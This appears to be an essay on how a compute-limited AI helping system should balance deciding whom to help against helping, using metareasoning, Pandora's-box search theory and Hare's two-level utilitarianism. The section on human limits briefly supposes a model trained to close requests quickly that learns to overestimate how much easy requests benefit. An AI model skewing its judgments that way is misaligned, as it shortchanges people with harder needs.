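# Deliberation Costs and Fixed Helping Rules for AI Systems with Limited Compute

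## Why choosing whom to help uses up the means of helping

An AI system that helps people has a limited supply of processing, or compute. Working out whom it would be best to help uses some of that supply and leaves less for helping. Deliberation cost is the compute, time and information-gathering that go into deciding what to do. Since the eighteenth century, moral philosophers have argued over a human version of the problem, which is whether someone who wants to do the most good should try to calculate, on each occasion, which act would achieve that.

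Suppose a system has 100 units of compute, helping one person takes one unit, and more than 100 people need help. If the system takes people as they come, it can help 100 of them. Some of those 100 will need the help badly, while others would have managed without it. The system has to assess people to tell them apart, and each unit of compute it uses for assessment means one fewer person helped. A system that assessed everyone would know exactly who should come first but have little or no compute left to help them. The best balance depends on how much compute an assessment takes, how reliable it is, and how widely people's needs differ.

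The system could also follow a helping rule, a fixed instruction about whom to help, how much, or in what order, which it applies without working out the best outcome in each case. Examples are "first come, first served" and "answer anyone who mentions chest pain before anyone who does not".

### What compute is and why it runs short

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are pieces of text often shorter than a word. It normally writes one token at a time, and each token requires another round of calculation on specialised chips. A model that reasons before it answers writes more tokens, so an operator can measure how long it deliberates and how much that costs. As of 2026, the large commercial developers charge business customers by the token for both the reasoning and the answer, and several let customers set how much a model may reason first. Customers therefore pay for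 the tokens a model uses to decide whom to help as well as those it uses to help them.

Choosing whom to help uses more than money. Chips that are busy with one request cannot serve another at the same time, and a person with an urgent problem may be beyond help by the time a careful answer arrives. Gathering information also takes time from the people in the queue, who have to answer the questions.

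Cheaper computing does less than one might expect to ease the tradeoff between choosing whom to help and helping them. If the price of a token halves, the same budget buys twice as many assessments and twice as much help, but each assessment still takes the place of the same amount of help. The problem disappears only when there is enough compute to help everyone in time, because then nobody has to choose whom to help.

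### What makes an act right, and how to pick one

Act consequentialism seems to be the moral view that most obviously calls for a search. It holds that an act is right if no available alternative would have a better outcome. Utilitarianism, which measures outcomes by well-being, is its best-known form. In *How To Be a Consequentialist About Everything*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2008) gives a slightly stricter test, that a right act must lead to a better outcome than any alternative. The two versions differ when acts tie, as they often will for a system that faces two people in equal need. The strict version would make it wrong to help either person, which Ord can hardly have intended, so the looser version is preferable.

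Critics have long complained that nobody has time to run such a test before acting. John Stuart Mill replied in 1861 that one might as well say Christianity cannot guide conduct because there is no time to read both Testaments before every act. He argued that humanity has had its whole past to learn which kinds of act tend to do good. It keeps the results as what he called secondary principles, such as the rules against theft and lying, and he thought people needed to return to the first principle, general happiness, only when secondary principles conflict. Mill compared this to sailors carrying an almanac with the astronomical calculations already done. Someone still had to do the calculations, but only once, on land, for every ship to use.

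Mill accepted that people could keep improving the rules, but this leaves open whether the rules determine what is right or only help people find it.

R. Eugene Bales's *Act-utilitarianism* (1971) distinguishes a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure, a distinction later writers often cite in answer to this problem. A criterion of rightness is what makes an act right or wrong, whether or not anyone can use it to decide. A decision procedure is the method an agent actually uses to choose. Lars Bergström's *Reflections on Consequentialism* (1996) traces the idea back at least to the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, but Bales used it to answer a family of objections.

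Bales (1973), in *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?*, a Polish translation of the article, sets these objections out. The mildest concerns a drowning man. A bystander who sits down to compare the merits of rescuing him and not rescuing him has, in effect, chosen not to. A harsher version turns on a regress. Suppose an agent can do A or B and wants to calculate which is better. Calculating is itself something the agent can do or leave undone, so there is a third option, C. Weighing up A, B and C is then a fourth option, D, and nothing in the theory seems to say where to stop. There is also an argument from what would happen if everybody reasoned this way, which Bales takes from Richard Brandt. A Frenchman in wartime England works out that heating his room beyond the official limit will make no difference to the war. He may be right, but if all of England reasons as he does, the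 war is lost. (This one ought to worry anybody who runs thousands of copies of the same model.)

Utilitarians usually answered that an agent should follow a rule of thumb when there is no time to think, or when thinking would take more time or effort than it is worth. The critics replied that the agent must still decide each time whether to follow the rule or to think, which restarts the regress.

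Bales replied that these objections count only against the procedure of estimating and comparing the probable consequences of each option, and not against the criterion itself. Even if the procedure is hopeless, it could still be true that right acts are the ones with the best outcomes. Similarly, someone trapped in a burning building who stops to work out the physics of jumping will burn, but that doesn't make Newton's laws useless. Bales admitted to having no method for finding the best act in every case, and could only advise looking at what had worked in similar situations.

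On this account, the criterion is still useful as a standard for judging rules. Bales judged a rule by whether accepting it would increase the number of right acts, but the running example shows a problem with this measure. A system that always picks someone almost as needy as the neediest person available never performs a right act, strictly speaking. A second system that picks the neediest person half the time and someone who needs nothing the other half scores far better on Bales's measure, but it may do much less good.

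Ord's (2005) thesis, *Consequentialism and decision procedures*, addresses the charge that consequentialism defeats itself, since a person who tries to apply it may predictably bring about worse outcomes than someone who follows another theory. The usual reply is that a consequentialist should decide in whichever way leads to the best outcome. Ord remarks that most texts mention this reply only briefly, although it may imply that consequentialists should give up calculating altogether. Ord evaluates decision procedures in the same way as acts, judging both directly by their consequences.

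A theory can advise against its own use without being incoherent. *Act utilitarianism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a gun with a misaligned sight, where the shooter has to aim two feet to the right to hit the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism compares investors who care only about total return and do best by buying an index fund and leaving it alone. By the consequentialist criterion, calculating is wrong whenever it leads to worse results than not calculating.

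### What changes when deciding has a price

The usual reasons for keeping people away from the calculation concern human faults. People make serious mistakes, overlook effects that are not obvious (the essay's example is a man who promises to watch a purse and then hands it to the first needy stranger), and put off friends who catch them weighing up the conversation. A designer might hope to build a system with none of these faults.

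Even if its assessments were perfect and its motives good, the system with 100 units may have no compute left to help anyone if it assesses everyone. It would then do worse than a system that chose whom to help at random. So even for a system that never miscalculates, the criterion for judging its actions differs from the procedure it should use to choose them, because deliberating uses compute that could go toward helping. Deliberation can still be appropriate in some cases. The Forum essay suggests that the cumbersome method may be worthwhile for large decisions that allow time for care, such as how to allocate government funding or which career to take up.

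Bergström thinks that defending a moral theory by separating its criterion of rightness from its decision procedure proves too much. Suppose someone with a free afternoon could go to the cinema or buy a lottery ticket. Ticket number 4711 will win a million dollars, which could go to Oxfam, and the buyer could ask for that number. If rightness depends on actual outcomes, the right act is to buy ticket 4711, although nobody could know it. Those who separate criterion from procedure must say that this ignorance doesn't affect whether the act is right. Bergström thinks moral norms are meant to guide people and that a norm of this kind cannot guide anyone.

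In this example, the counterpart to ticket 4711 is the group of 100 people who would gain most from help. The system could spend its 100 units on exactly those people without assessing anyone, and if actual outcomes determine what is right, any other choice is wrong. But no procedure can identify those people without using some of those units.

One can accept Bergström's point here and keep Bales's distinction. The Stanford entry describes consequentialists who judge acts by expected outcomes, meaning what is likely given the evidence. This reading is more useful for comparing ways of using compute, because it compares each procedure with others that a system could actually run and excludes lucky guesses. Bales's distinction still matters on this reading, because finding the act with the best expected outcome can take a lot of deliberation.

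### How much help is owed

How much anyone has to help is an older question than how to help well. Most moral views include a duty of aid, which requires benefiting people in need even at some sacrifice to oneself. In Peter Singer's well-known example, a passer-by can save a child drowning in a shallow pond but will get their clothes dirty. Singer argued that there is no morally relevant difference between this case and famine relief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* reports that others, in reply, place emergency rescue under a separate and stronger duty. They point out that many people think someone on the way to make an urgent donation that would save two lives should still stop for the child.

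Under act consequentialism, a person must keep giving for as long as others gain more than the giver loses, and spending an evening watching television is wrong if spending it at the food bank would do more good. The demandingness objection is that no reasonable morality requires this much. The objection concerns the burden on the person who has the duty and leaves out the burden on those who go without help. Deciding can also burden the person who has the duty. Thorstad and Mogensen, in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, describe a "Problem of Decision-Making Demandingness", which arises because even mundane choices may affect the distant future in ways nobody can foresee, and they argue that simple shortcuts are often the rational response.

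In the sense associated with Samuel Scheffler, a prerogative is a moral permission to do less than the best because of the sacrifice that doing the best would require of the agent.

A helping rule can look like a moral prerogative because it often permits a system to stop short of the best outcome. Whether it is one depends on what justifies the permission, and an AI system may have no comfort or projects of its own to protect. Should a system with limited compute follow fixed helping rules or decide case by case? And when a rule lets it do less than the best, does the rule work as a moral prerogative or as something else?

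Consequentialists disagree less about the first question than their labels suggest. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that they should all prescribe a decision procedure in which rules dominate, which leaves them to dispute whether rules also belong in the criterion of rightness. Four answers have been worked out in enough detail to compare:

- Metered case-by-case deliberation has the system estimate outcomes afresh each time, and stop when another step of thought would cost more than it is expected to gain.
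- Two-level utilitarianism, R. M. Hare's view, has agents follow simple principles for the most part, and calculate only in certain cases and when choosing the principles.
- Peter Railton's sophisticated consequentialist is committed to the best outcomes but to no particular way of deciding, and so may help out of settled dispositions without calculating at all.
- Rule consequentialism makes the rules part of what rightness is: an act is right if the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences allow it.

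## Deciding case by case, with deliberation limited to what it is worth

The argument for deciding case by case starts from the idea that deliberating is an act like any other, one that uses compute and has effects. A system that takes this into account will think about a case for as long as the thinking is likely to do more good than the same compute would do elsewhere, and then act.

Case-by-case optimization looks hard to beat when deliberation is limited to what it is worth. A system that meters its deliberation can do what any given helping rule requires when further thought isn't worth the compute, and something better when it is. If the metering were accurate and required no compute, the system would never do worse on average than the rule, and it would do better wherever people differ in ways the rule ignores. For example, a rule that puts chest pain first doesn't help a caller who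 mentions only a numb arm and an aching jaw. A metered system can use a few extra tokens on that caller and none on a caller who wants to know the opening hours.

Metering also deals neatly with Bales's drowning man, since a minute's thought is very unlikely to change the bystander's mind and may cost the man his life. (Somebody still has to judge what thinking is worth, and that judgment has a price too.)

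### What another step of thought is worth

Metareasoning is reasoning about how to reason and how much. In *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (1989), Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman credit the statistician I. J. Good with the basic idea. In 1952 Good distinguished rationality that ignores the effort inference takes from rationality that accounts for it, and in 1968 he proposed using the second kind to control how a chess program searches for moves. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into working programs in the late 1980s.

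The central quantity in this approach is the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in a choice from one more step of thought, minus the cost of that step. For example, suppose two people are waiting and the system can help only one of them. Ana would gain 0.6. Ben would gain either 0.3 or 0.8 with equal probability, which averages 0.55. If the system stops thinking now, it should help Ana.

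Now suppose the system could assess Ben first. Half the time it would find that Ben would gain 0.3, and it would still help Ana. The other half of the time it would find that Ben would gain 0.8, so it would help him instead and do 0.2 more good than by helping Ana. On average the assessment improves the choice by 0.1, so it is worth making if the compute it uses would do less than 0.1 of good elsewhere. If Ben stood to gain either 0.3 or 0.5, the assessment would be worth nothing because neither result could change the choice.

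This leads to the stopping rule in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), a paper that dates from 1990. The system keeps taking the reasoning step with the highest expected net value until no step has a positive value, then takes the action that looks best.

Russell and Wefald used board games as a convenient test, because a program can always examine more positions before it moves. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989) describes their Othello program, which soundly beat a standard search while examining far fewer positions, although both programs scored positions in the same way. Russell's later version won six games to two against a standard search six moves deep, examining about 76,000 positions to its opponent's roughly 4.6 million. Eight games are too few to show which program plays better, but luck is unlikely to explain a sixtyfold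 difference in positions examined.

These programs estimated the value of thinking as if they could take only one more step, and Russell and Wefald conceded that this assumption fails in general. Suppose Ben would gain 0.9 if two separate tests both came back positive and 0.2 otherwise, and each test has an even chance of a positive result. Ana still gains 0.6. After one positive test, Ben's expected gain is only 0.55, so a single test can never change the choice, and a system that looks one step ahead will not run it. But there is a one-in-four chance that both tests would be positive and show that Ben gains 0.3 more than Ana, which makes the pair worth 0.075 on average. If each test costs 0.02 and the system runs the second only after a positive first, the expected cost is 0.03. This is less than the expected benefit, so the system should run the first test.

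*Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the definition that avoids this mistake, and credits it to Russell and Wefald. It defines the value of a step as the improvement from taking it and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of the whole sequence. This is the right quantity, but it is much harder to calculate because the system has to consider the later steps it might take. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) proved that whenever looking one step ahead favours more thought, the best policy also continues. The one-step method therefore stops too soon in some cases, but it never keeps a system thinking when it should act.

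Hay and colleagues also showed that a system that limits deliberation to what it is worth will take, on average, no more steps than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a step. In the first example, knowing Ben's exact gain is worth 0.1, so if each step costs 0.01, the system should average no more than ten steps. It can take more in a particular case. If the evidence stays evenly balanced, the next step may always look worthwhile, and the total cost of deliberating can exceed what the decision was worth. An operator who has promised people an answer by a certain time would need to add a hard limit.

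Helping people differs from playing Othello because the person in need may get worse while the system computes. Horvitz and colleagues designed their method for such a case. In their example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing. If her lungs are failing and nobody puts her on a ventilator, her heart may stop. If they are not failing, a ventilator could mean a long stay in hospital and a risk of pneumonia. A program has to estimate the probability of respiratory failure and recommend a ventilator if that probability is above a threshold. The researchers made the benefit of treatment shrink with each moment of delay, to account for the harm to the patient from waiting for a better estimate.

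On the computer Horvitz and colleagues used, one version of the full calculation had 144 parts of about 12 seconds each, for a total of nearly half an hour. The program did not need to finish, because it kept an upper and a lower limit on the probability, and the gap between them halved about every 36 seconds. They found that the calculation could cross the threshold for treatment well before it was complete, after which continuing for more precision would have been worse for the patient. They used trial calculations and estimated values for the outcomes, not real patients, so their result shows that the method can work but not how often it would.

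### A cut-off for every option

Calculating the value of each step as it comes is laborious. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), by the economist Martin Weitzman, describes a kind of search in which all the numbers needed to guide it can be calculated beforehand. Pandora faces a row of closed boxes, each containing a prize. She knows the odds of the possible prizes in each box but not which one it holds, and each box costs something to open. She may open as many as she likes, in any order, but can keep only one prize.

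Pandora's best strategy is to give every box a cut-off, which Weitzman calls its reservation price. This is the size of a guaranteed prize that would leave her indifferent between taking it and paying to open the box. Leaving aside interest and delay, the cut-off z for a box with cost c and prize v solves

c = the expected value of max(v − z, 0).

The right-hand side is the expected amount by which the prize exceeds z, counting any shortfall as zero. Pandora opens the boxes in order of their cut-offs, highest first, and stops once she has found a prize bigger than every remaining cut-off. She can calculate each cut-off from that box alone, so the strategy takes little computation.

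In Weitzman's example, a firm chooses which of two research projects to try first. Alpha costs 15 and will save either 55 or 100, with equal chances. Omega costs 20 and has a one in five chance of saving 240, and otherwise saves nothing. The firm does better to start with omega, although alpha is cheaper, safer and better on average, and most people would try it first. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) gives cut-offs of 70 for alpha and 140 for omega in the version without interest. Starting with omega yields 78 on average, against 75 for starting with alpha, because the firm can stop at once if omega succeeds. If it started with alpha, it would go on to try omega whatever alpha saved.

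A box's cut-off depends only on how good the box might be, so making its bad outcomes worse doesn't change the cut-off. A message that is probably trivial but might come from someone in serious danger can therefore be worth assessing before one from someone whose need is certainly moderate. A system that ranked people only by expected need would assess them in the wrong order.

Weitzman acknowledged that the strategy depends heavily on its assumptions, writing that "Pandora's Rule does not readily generalize." It can fail if opening one box reveals something about the others, or if Pandora can open only a limited number of boxes, as is the case for a system with a fixed compute budget. Olszewski and Weber, in *A More General Pandora Rule?*, point out that it also doesn't cover searches where the payoff depends on all the prizes found and not only the best one. A system that helps many people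 faces this kind of search, but it can still use a cut-off if there are enough people to help and the good done to each adds up, as in the following calculation.

### One hundred units of compute

The system in the earlier example has 100 units, and helping someone takes one unit. We assume that the benefit of help is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and that there are far more people than the system can reach. Assessing someone takes c units and reveals exactly how much they would gain.

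If the system helps everyone who comes, the average benefit is 0.5 per unit of compute and the total is 50. It can instead assess people one at a time and help only those who would gain more than some cut-off t. The best cut-off equals the whole procedure's benefit per unit of compute. Helping a person uses a unit that would otherwise have produced a benefit of t, so it is worthwhile only if that person would gain more than t.

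To find t, price the compute at what it could achieve elsewhere. An assessment uses c units and so costs ct. With probability 1 − t it turns up someone above the cut-off, and such a person gains on average (1 − t)/2 more than the cut-off. At the best cut-off the cost of one more assessment equals what it can be expected to bring in:

ct = (1 − t)²/2.

This is Weitzman's equation for an endless row of identical boxes, with ct as the price of opening one. Solving it gives

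t = (1 + c) − √((1 + c)² − 1).

| Cost of an assessment | Cut-off | People assessed | People helped | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assessment | none | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 0.868 | 705 | 93 | 86.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.642 | 218 | 78 | 64.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 133 | 67 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.382 | 89 | 55 | 38.2 |

When each assessment takes 0.1 units, the system spends about 22 of its 100 units on assessing people. It helps 22 fewer people than it would without assessments, but they gain 0.82 each on average, and the total gain rises from 50 to 64.2. At 0.25 units per assessment, the higher average gain exactly offsets the smaller number of people helped. Above that, assessing people does less good than not assessing them, even though every assessment is perfectly accurate and the system makes the best possible use of it.

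The limit of 0.25 depends on how much the benefit of help varies from person to person. If benefits range only from 0.4 to 0.6, the average is still 0.5 and helping everyone who comes still yields 50, but there is far less to gain from choosing. Assessment is then worthwhile only if it takes less than 0.05 units of compute. Even if it takes 0.01, it raises the total only to 55.3, compared with 86.8 when benefits vary widely. In general, the limit is the average amount by which a person's benefit exceeds the mean, counting those below the mean as zero, divided by the mean. This is 0.125 / 0.5 = 0.25 in the original case and 0.025 / 0.5 = 0.05 in the narrower one.

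The same calculation applies to unreliable assessments, because the system can act only on its estimates. If people's true benefits range from 0 to 1 but a crude assessment yields estimates spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, the limit is again 0.05, so the assessment is worth making only if it takes very little compute.

The resulting procedure is itself a fixed helping rule of assessing each person and helping anyone who would gain more than 0.64. When assessment costs more than 0.25, the best procedure is the even simpler rule of helping whoever comes next. As long as the cost of assessment and the mix of people stay the same, t only needs to be solved for once, because solving again for each new person would use compute and give the same answer.

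A defender of case-by-case decisions can fairly reply that conditions change. People who write in during a flood have different needs from those who write in on an ordinary day. The best cut-off also changes when only a few units are left or only a few people are waiting, because the assumption of an endless pool no longer holds. A system that could notice such changes and recalculate would outperform one that kept its old cut-off, provided the benefit outweighed the compute needed to do so.

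### When the best choice is too hard to find

In the running example, everyone looks alike until the system assesses them, but in practice a system often knows something about each person beforehand. It might then do best to help one person straight away, assess another, and ignore a third. This makes the problem far harder, even for Pandora, who wants only one prize.

Fu, Li and Liu (2022), in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, studied the case where Pandora may take a box without opening it. Simple cut-offs no longer guarantee the best result, because the right order for opening two boxes can depend on what she finds in a third. They proved that finding the best policy is NP-hard, so unless a widely held assumption in computer science is wrong, no method can solve every such problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of its size. A system that tried to decide perfectly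 how much to deliberate could use more compute on that decision than on everything else.

Approximate answers are much easier to get. Fu and colleagues also give a method that comes as close to the best result as one likes in a manageable time, although that time grows as the standard gets stricter. The better of two crude strategies, following Weitzman's cut-offs or taking the box with the highest expected prize without opening it, always yields at least half of the best possible result. Beyhaghi and Cai report an earlier finding that if Pandora must decide in advance, for every box, whether she would open it before taking it, her best plan is always worth at least 80% of what she could achieve with complete freedom to adapt. A good rule about when to investigate can therefore keep most of the value of deciding case by case, at least where there is one prize to choose.

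Deciding case by case is even harder when acts affect one another. Stenseke (2024), in *On the computational complexity of ethics*, asks which moral problems a computer could solve exactly in a reasonable time, and starts with a non-moral example. A customer at a salad bar could take every ingredient that tastes good enough by itself. This requires considering each ingredient only once, but some of them may taste bad together, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple. To be sure of the best salad, the customer would have to consider every combination, and 30 ingredients allow 1,073,741,823 of them. At one combination a second, that would take about 34 years.

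Stenseke then imagines a consequentialist machine with an oracle that instantly reveals the outcome of anything it might do. Finding the best single act is easy because the machine asks only one question per act. Finding the best pair is also manageable. But if the machine may combine any number of acts, and their joint effect can differ from the sum of their separate effects, each additional act roughly doubles the number of questions. If the order of the acts also matters, the number grows even faster. With four possible acts, the machine must ask 15 questions if order doesn't matter and 64 if it does.

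Without the oracle, the machine also has to predict outcomes for itself. A common method represents causes and effects as a network of probabilities, and Stenseke cites proofs that prediction in such networks is NP-hard in general, whether exact or approximate to a guaranteed accuracy. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

How much this counts against case-by-case decisions depends on the kind of help. If helping one person does not affect what others gain, as in the running example, the system can judge each person separately without considering combinations. Combinations matter when a system allocates vaccines, because protecting one person also protects that person's neighbours, or when it plans a rescue in which the order of the stops determines who survives. Even then, the results concern exact solutions to the hardest cases. Stenseke notes that small problems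 may cause no trouble in practice and that many hard ones have structure a clever method can exploit.

The results do not favour rules in general either. Stenseke finds similar obstacles for machines that follow duties or learn virtues, because working out what a general rule implies in a particular situation can be as hard as predicting consequences, and sometimes no method can do it. A rule simple enough to apply at a glance, such as taking every ingredient above a certain standard, avoids this difficulty but occasionally produces a bad salad. A metered system accepts a similar drawback when it stops before finding the best act, so Stenseke's conclusion is a much stronger objection to a machine that must find the best act than to one that stops when further deliberation is no longer worthwhile.

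### Weighing information without maximizing good

All of this may seem to assume that the system is trying to produce the most good. Many people think morality also includes duties, such as fairness or honesty, that do not reduce to good outcomes. Theories built on such duties are called deontological. The philosopher Holly Smith has argued that deontological theories that tie duties to the agent's beliefs cannot correctly explain when someone ought to find out more before acting.

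Smith's example is a manager who has to lay off either Max or Mina. Justice requires laying off the less productive one, but the manager has no idea which that is. The manager could investigate today and decide tomorrow, or could lay off Max now because Max was hired more recently. Clearly the manager should investigate. But Smith thinks a blanket duty to gather information would give poor advice, because gathering it sometimes isn't worth the effort. The alternative is to justify investigating as a way to fulfil other duties. Smith replies that investigating also creates the duty it helps to fulfil, and that creating a duty and then fulfilling it earns no moral credit. If it did, people ought to make onerous promises just to keep them.

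Lee-Stronach, in *Duty and Ignorance*, answers that the manager needs only degrees of confidence and some ranking of outcomes by how well they respect the duty. If the just outcome has a value of 0 and the unjust one about −1, acting now has an expected value of about −0.5, because there is a roughly even chance of laying off the wrong person. If an investigation would be 99% accurate, investigating first raises the expected value to about −0.01. The manager therefore ought to investigate, and this result doesn't require assigning positive value to fulfilling a duty.

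The calculation has the same form as the one about Ana and Ben. In both, information is valuable because it might change the choice. The manager can also include the downsides of investigating. If the only way to compare Max and Mina were to read their private messages, the wrong done to them might outweigh the 0.49 gained by investigating. Similarly, a system whose job was to treat the neediest person first, as a matter of fairness, could weigh how much an assessment would reduce the chance of treating people in the wrong order against the wait it would impose on everyone else.

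Some deontologists will object to multiplying the seriousness of a wrong by its probability. Lee-Stronach grants that deontologists do not yet have a complete decision theory, but notes that existing theories allow for risk aversion and for values that cannot be compared. This reply seems right as far as it goes. A duty-based theory that refused to weigh information would have to treat a ten-second check and a ten-week inquiry alike. People who reject consequentialism can therefore still limit deliberation to what it is worth, though they will disagree with consequentialists about what should be weighed.

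### How current models meter their thinking

Commercial language models already limit their deliberation in several ways, the simplest of which is a setting. OpenAI lets developers choose among levels of reasoning effort, and in 2025 Anthropic and Google introduced budgets that cap how many tokens a model may use for reasoning before it answers. Such a setting works like a rule about deliberation, because the developer usually chooses it in advance for a whole class of requests.

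Other methods leave more of the decision to the system. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router to ChatGPT that sends simple questions to a fast model and harder ones to a model that reasons at length. Anthropic's Claude models gained adaptive thinking in 2026, which lets the model decide from the request whether to reason and for how long, with the effort setting as a guide. This is closer to what Russell and Wefald had in mind, although the model learned in training when to stop and does not calculate the value of each step.

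Developers can also train a model by rewarding it for good answers and subtracting a penalty for the length of its reasoning, so that it learns to save long deliberation for problems where it helps. Some researchers have based the reward directly on the value of computation. They had a model write several chains of reasoning for the same problem, scored each by how much it improved the chance of a correct answer, minus a penalty for its length, and then trained the model on the chains that scored best.

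These methods partly limit deliberation to what it is worth, but they leave gaps for a system that has to choose whom to help. Adaptive reasoning responds mainly to how hard a question looks, whereas the value of thinking depends on how much the answer matters. Deciding which of two people to help first may be very difficult and yet hardly matter, because both would gain about the same.

The other gap is that neither effort settings nor compute penalties built into training take account of the people still waiting. In the calculation with 100 units, the right penalty for using a unit of compute is the good it would do for somebody else, which is 0.64 when an assessment uses 0.1 units. That penalty should rise when needier people join the queue and fall almost to nothing when there is compute to spare. An effort setting balances the quality of one customer's answer against that customer's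 bill and waiting time, while a penalty built into training stays wherever the developer set it. An operator who wanted a model to deliberate only as much as it was worth to everyone would therefore have to set the penalty from outside and keep adjusting it as the queue changed.

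## Two-level utilitarianism: rules for ordinary cases, calculation for the rest

The calculation with 100 units produced a cut-off that a system could work out once and then apply to everyone. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare built a similar moral theory, which in *Moral Thinking* (1981) distinguishes two levels of thought. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles they learned while growing up, such as keeping promises. At the critical level, they work out what would be best for everyone affected. Hare thought people should stay at the intuitive level most of the time.

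Whether a system follows a rule or calculates, its act is right if critical thinking with full knowledge would recommend it. In *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*, Hare calls the act most likely to be right "rational". Suppose a system follows a rule to serve the most urgent request first, and it later turns out that a less urgent caller would have gained more. If the rule was well chosen, the system acted rationally but did not do the right thing.

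### The archangel and the prole

Hare's *Moral Conflicts* (1978) describes two imaginary extremes. The archangel has superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, and it needs no principles because it can survey the consequences of every option "in a moment of time". The prole, named after the proles in George Orwell's *1984*, cannot think critically even at leisure and has to get principles from other people. Hare thought everyone resembles both to some degree. He did not think philosophy could settle when to think like one or the other, because that depends on how far people can trust their own powers on a given occasion.

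Critical thinking is demanding because of what Hare took "ought" to mean. Anyone who says that a person ought to do something must accept the same judgement about every exactly similar situation, whichever position they would occupy in it. The thinker therefore has to imagine being each person affected, with that person's preferences, and give everyone's preferences equal weight. McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, gives the example of a driver who wants to park where somebody has left a bicycle. If the driver's wish to park is stronger than the owner's wish for the bicycle to stay there, the driver should move it. When more people are involved, the thinker adds up the strength of their preferences.

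The archangel can calculate what is best for any number of people without using up time or compute. A system with limited compute might be able to do this for any one person in a queue, but still have to rely on fixed rules for the queue as a whole, as a prole would.

### How critical thinking chooses the principles

Hare imagines an archangel bringing up ordinary children. It would give them general principles that they could not break without feeling great revulsion, because they would make mistakes if they calculated on every occasion. It would also teach them as much critical thinking as they could manage. The best principles are the ones that, when people accept them, bring their actions closest to what the archangel would choose.

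These may not be the principles that would work best if everyone followed them perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives the example of a principle that permits adultery when a marriage is already breaking up. If people applied it correctly, it might do more good than a plain prohibition. But some people easily persuade themselves that a marriage is breaking up, so getting people to accept the plain prohibition may work better.

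Limited compute can similarly favor simpler helping rules. "Serve the most urgent request first, unless someone with a less urgent request would gain more" picks out better acts than "serve the most urgent request first". But a system that follows the longer rule has to use compute to check for the exception on every request, and the check changes what it does on only a few. The shorter rule may do more good overall, even if the system never misapplies the longer one.

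Hare also argued that people who choose principles should weigh each case by how likely it is. If wearing a seat belt reduces the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increases it in 5%, it makes sense to wear one. Hare thought philosophers who reject a principle because of one bizarre case make the same mistake as someone who rejects seat belts because a driver might need to be thrown clear of a burning car.

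Hare recognised that the size of the effects matters as well as the percentages. Suppose an operator compares serving the most urgent request first with serving people in order of arrival. On each of 95 days out of 100, the urgency rule does 10 more units of good. On each of the other five, when many callers exaggerate, it does 40 fewer. On average it is better by 9.5 − 2 = 7.5 units a day. If it did 200 fewer units on each bad day, it would be worse by an average of half a unit a day, even though it would still be the better rule on 95% of days.

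### Three occasions for critical thinking

The archangel's pupils would need critical thinking when their principles conflict, which Hare expected to happen rarely if the principles were well chosen. In his example, he has promised to take his children on a picnic when an old friend from Australia arrives in Oxford for the afternoon and wants to see the colleges. A helping system could face a similar conflict if it had one rule to serve the most urgent request first and another not to abandon anyone halfway. If a more urgent request arrives while it is helping somebody, it cannot follow both rules and has to estimate whether the newcomer would gain more from immediate help than the first person would lose from the interruption.

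More rarely, no principles conflict but the case is so unusual that the principles may not suit it. Suppose the system has 60 units of compute left, the most urgent request needs all of them, and 60 other people need one unit each. The urgency rule gives everything to one person. Whoever wrote the rule probably assumed all requests take about the same compute. Hare could set aside fantastic cases because people are unlikely to encounter them in a lifetime, but a service that handles ten million requests a day will get a one-in-a-million case about ten times a day. Its rules can still give such cases little weight, but it needs some way to handle them. It also has to detect that they are unusual, which may take compute.

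Hare thought that choosing the principles themselves was by far the most important use of critical thinking. People have to do this again from time to time because circumstances change. For the urgency rule, this means comparing it, at a time when nobody is waiting for an answer, with alternatives such as first come, first served. The comparison can be thorough and still use little compute per request. If it takes 1,000 units and the resulting rule governs a million requests, it adds only 0.001 units to each.

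### Which human limits an AI system shares

The children in Hare's account need principles because they lack the time, information and self-mastery to avoid deceiving themselves. Munzer (1984), in *Intuition and Security in Moral Philosophy*, lists similar limits (bias, prejudice and insufficient time) and notes that these also motivate rule utilitarianism. An AI system shares some of these limits more than others.

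An AI system with limited compute is also short of time. It may know more medicine than any human dispatcher but know nothing about a caller except what the caller has written.

Self-deception is harder to judge. Hare calls this "cooking" one's thinking, as when people persuade themselves that a lie to get out of trouble does them a lot of good and does others little harm. A system with no comforts or projects of its own has less reason to do this, but training could produce a similar fault. If a developer rewards a model for closing requests quickly, the model may learn to overestimate how much people with easy problems would gain from its help. Further calculation by the same model might not correct the error.

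Hare's remaining reason for simple principles is that people can learn only principles of limited complexity, and those principles have to be general enough to cover new situations. Without them, he says, acting would be like driving a car without having learned how, and deciding afresh at each moment what to do with the steering wheel and the brake. A computer can store thousands of rules with long lists of exceptions, but the compute needed to find out whether a rule applies may limit it a great deal. A system can follow "answer anyone who mentions chest pain first" just by reading the messages, but to follow "answer whoever would lose most by waiting" it has to assess everybody. Hare allowed that people who can handle more complex principles should have them. By the same reasoning, an AI system could have more detailed rules than a person, provided they take little compute to apply.

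*Decision Procedures for Artificial Moral Agents*, a 2023 NeurIPS workshop paper, similarly argues that the right procedure depends on an agent's capacities, so some artificial agents should use different procedures from humans. The paper connects this with the paradox of hedonism, in which people who aim directly at pleasure tend to get less of it. An artificial agent without the psychology that causes the paradox might be able to pursue its goal directly.

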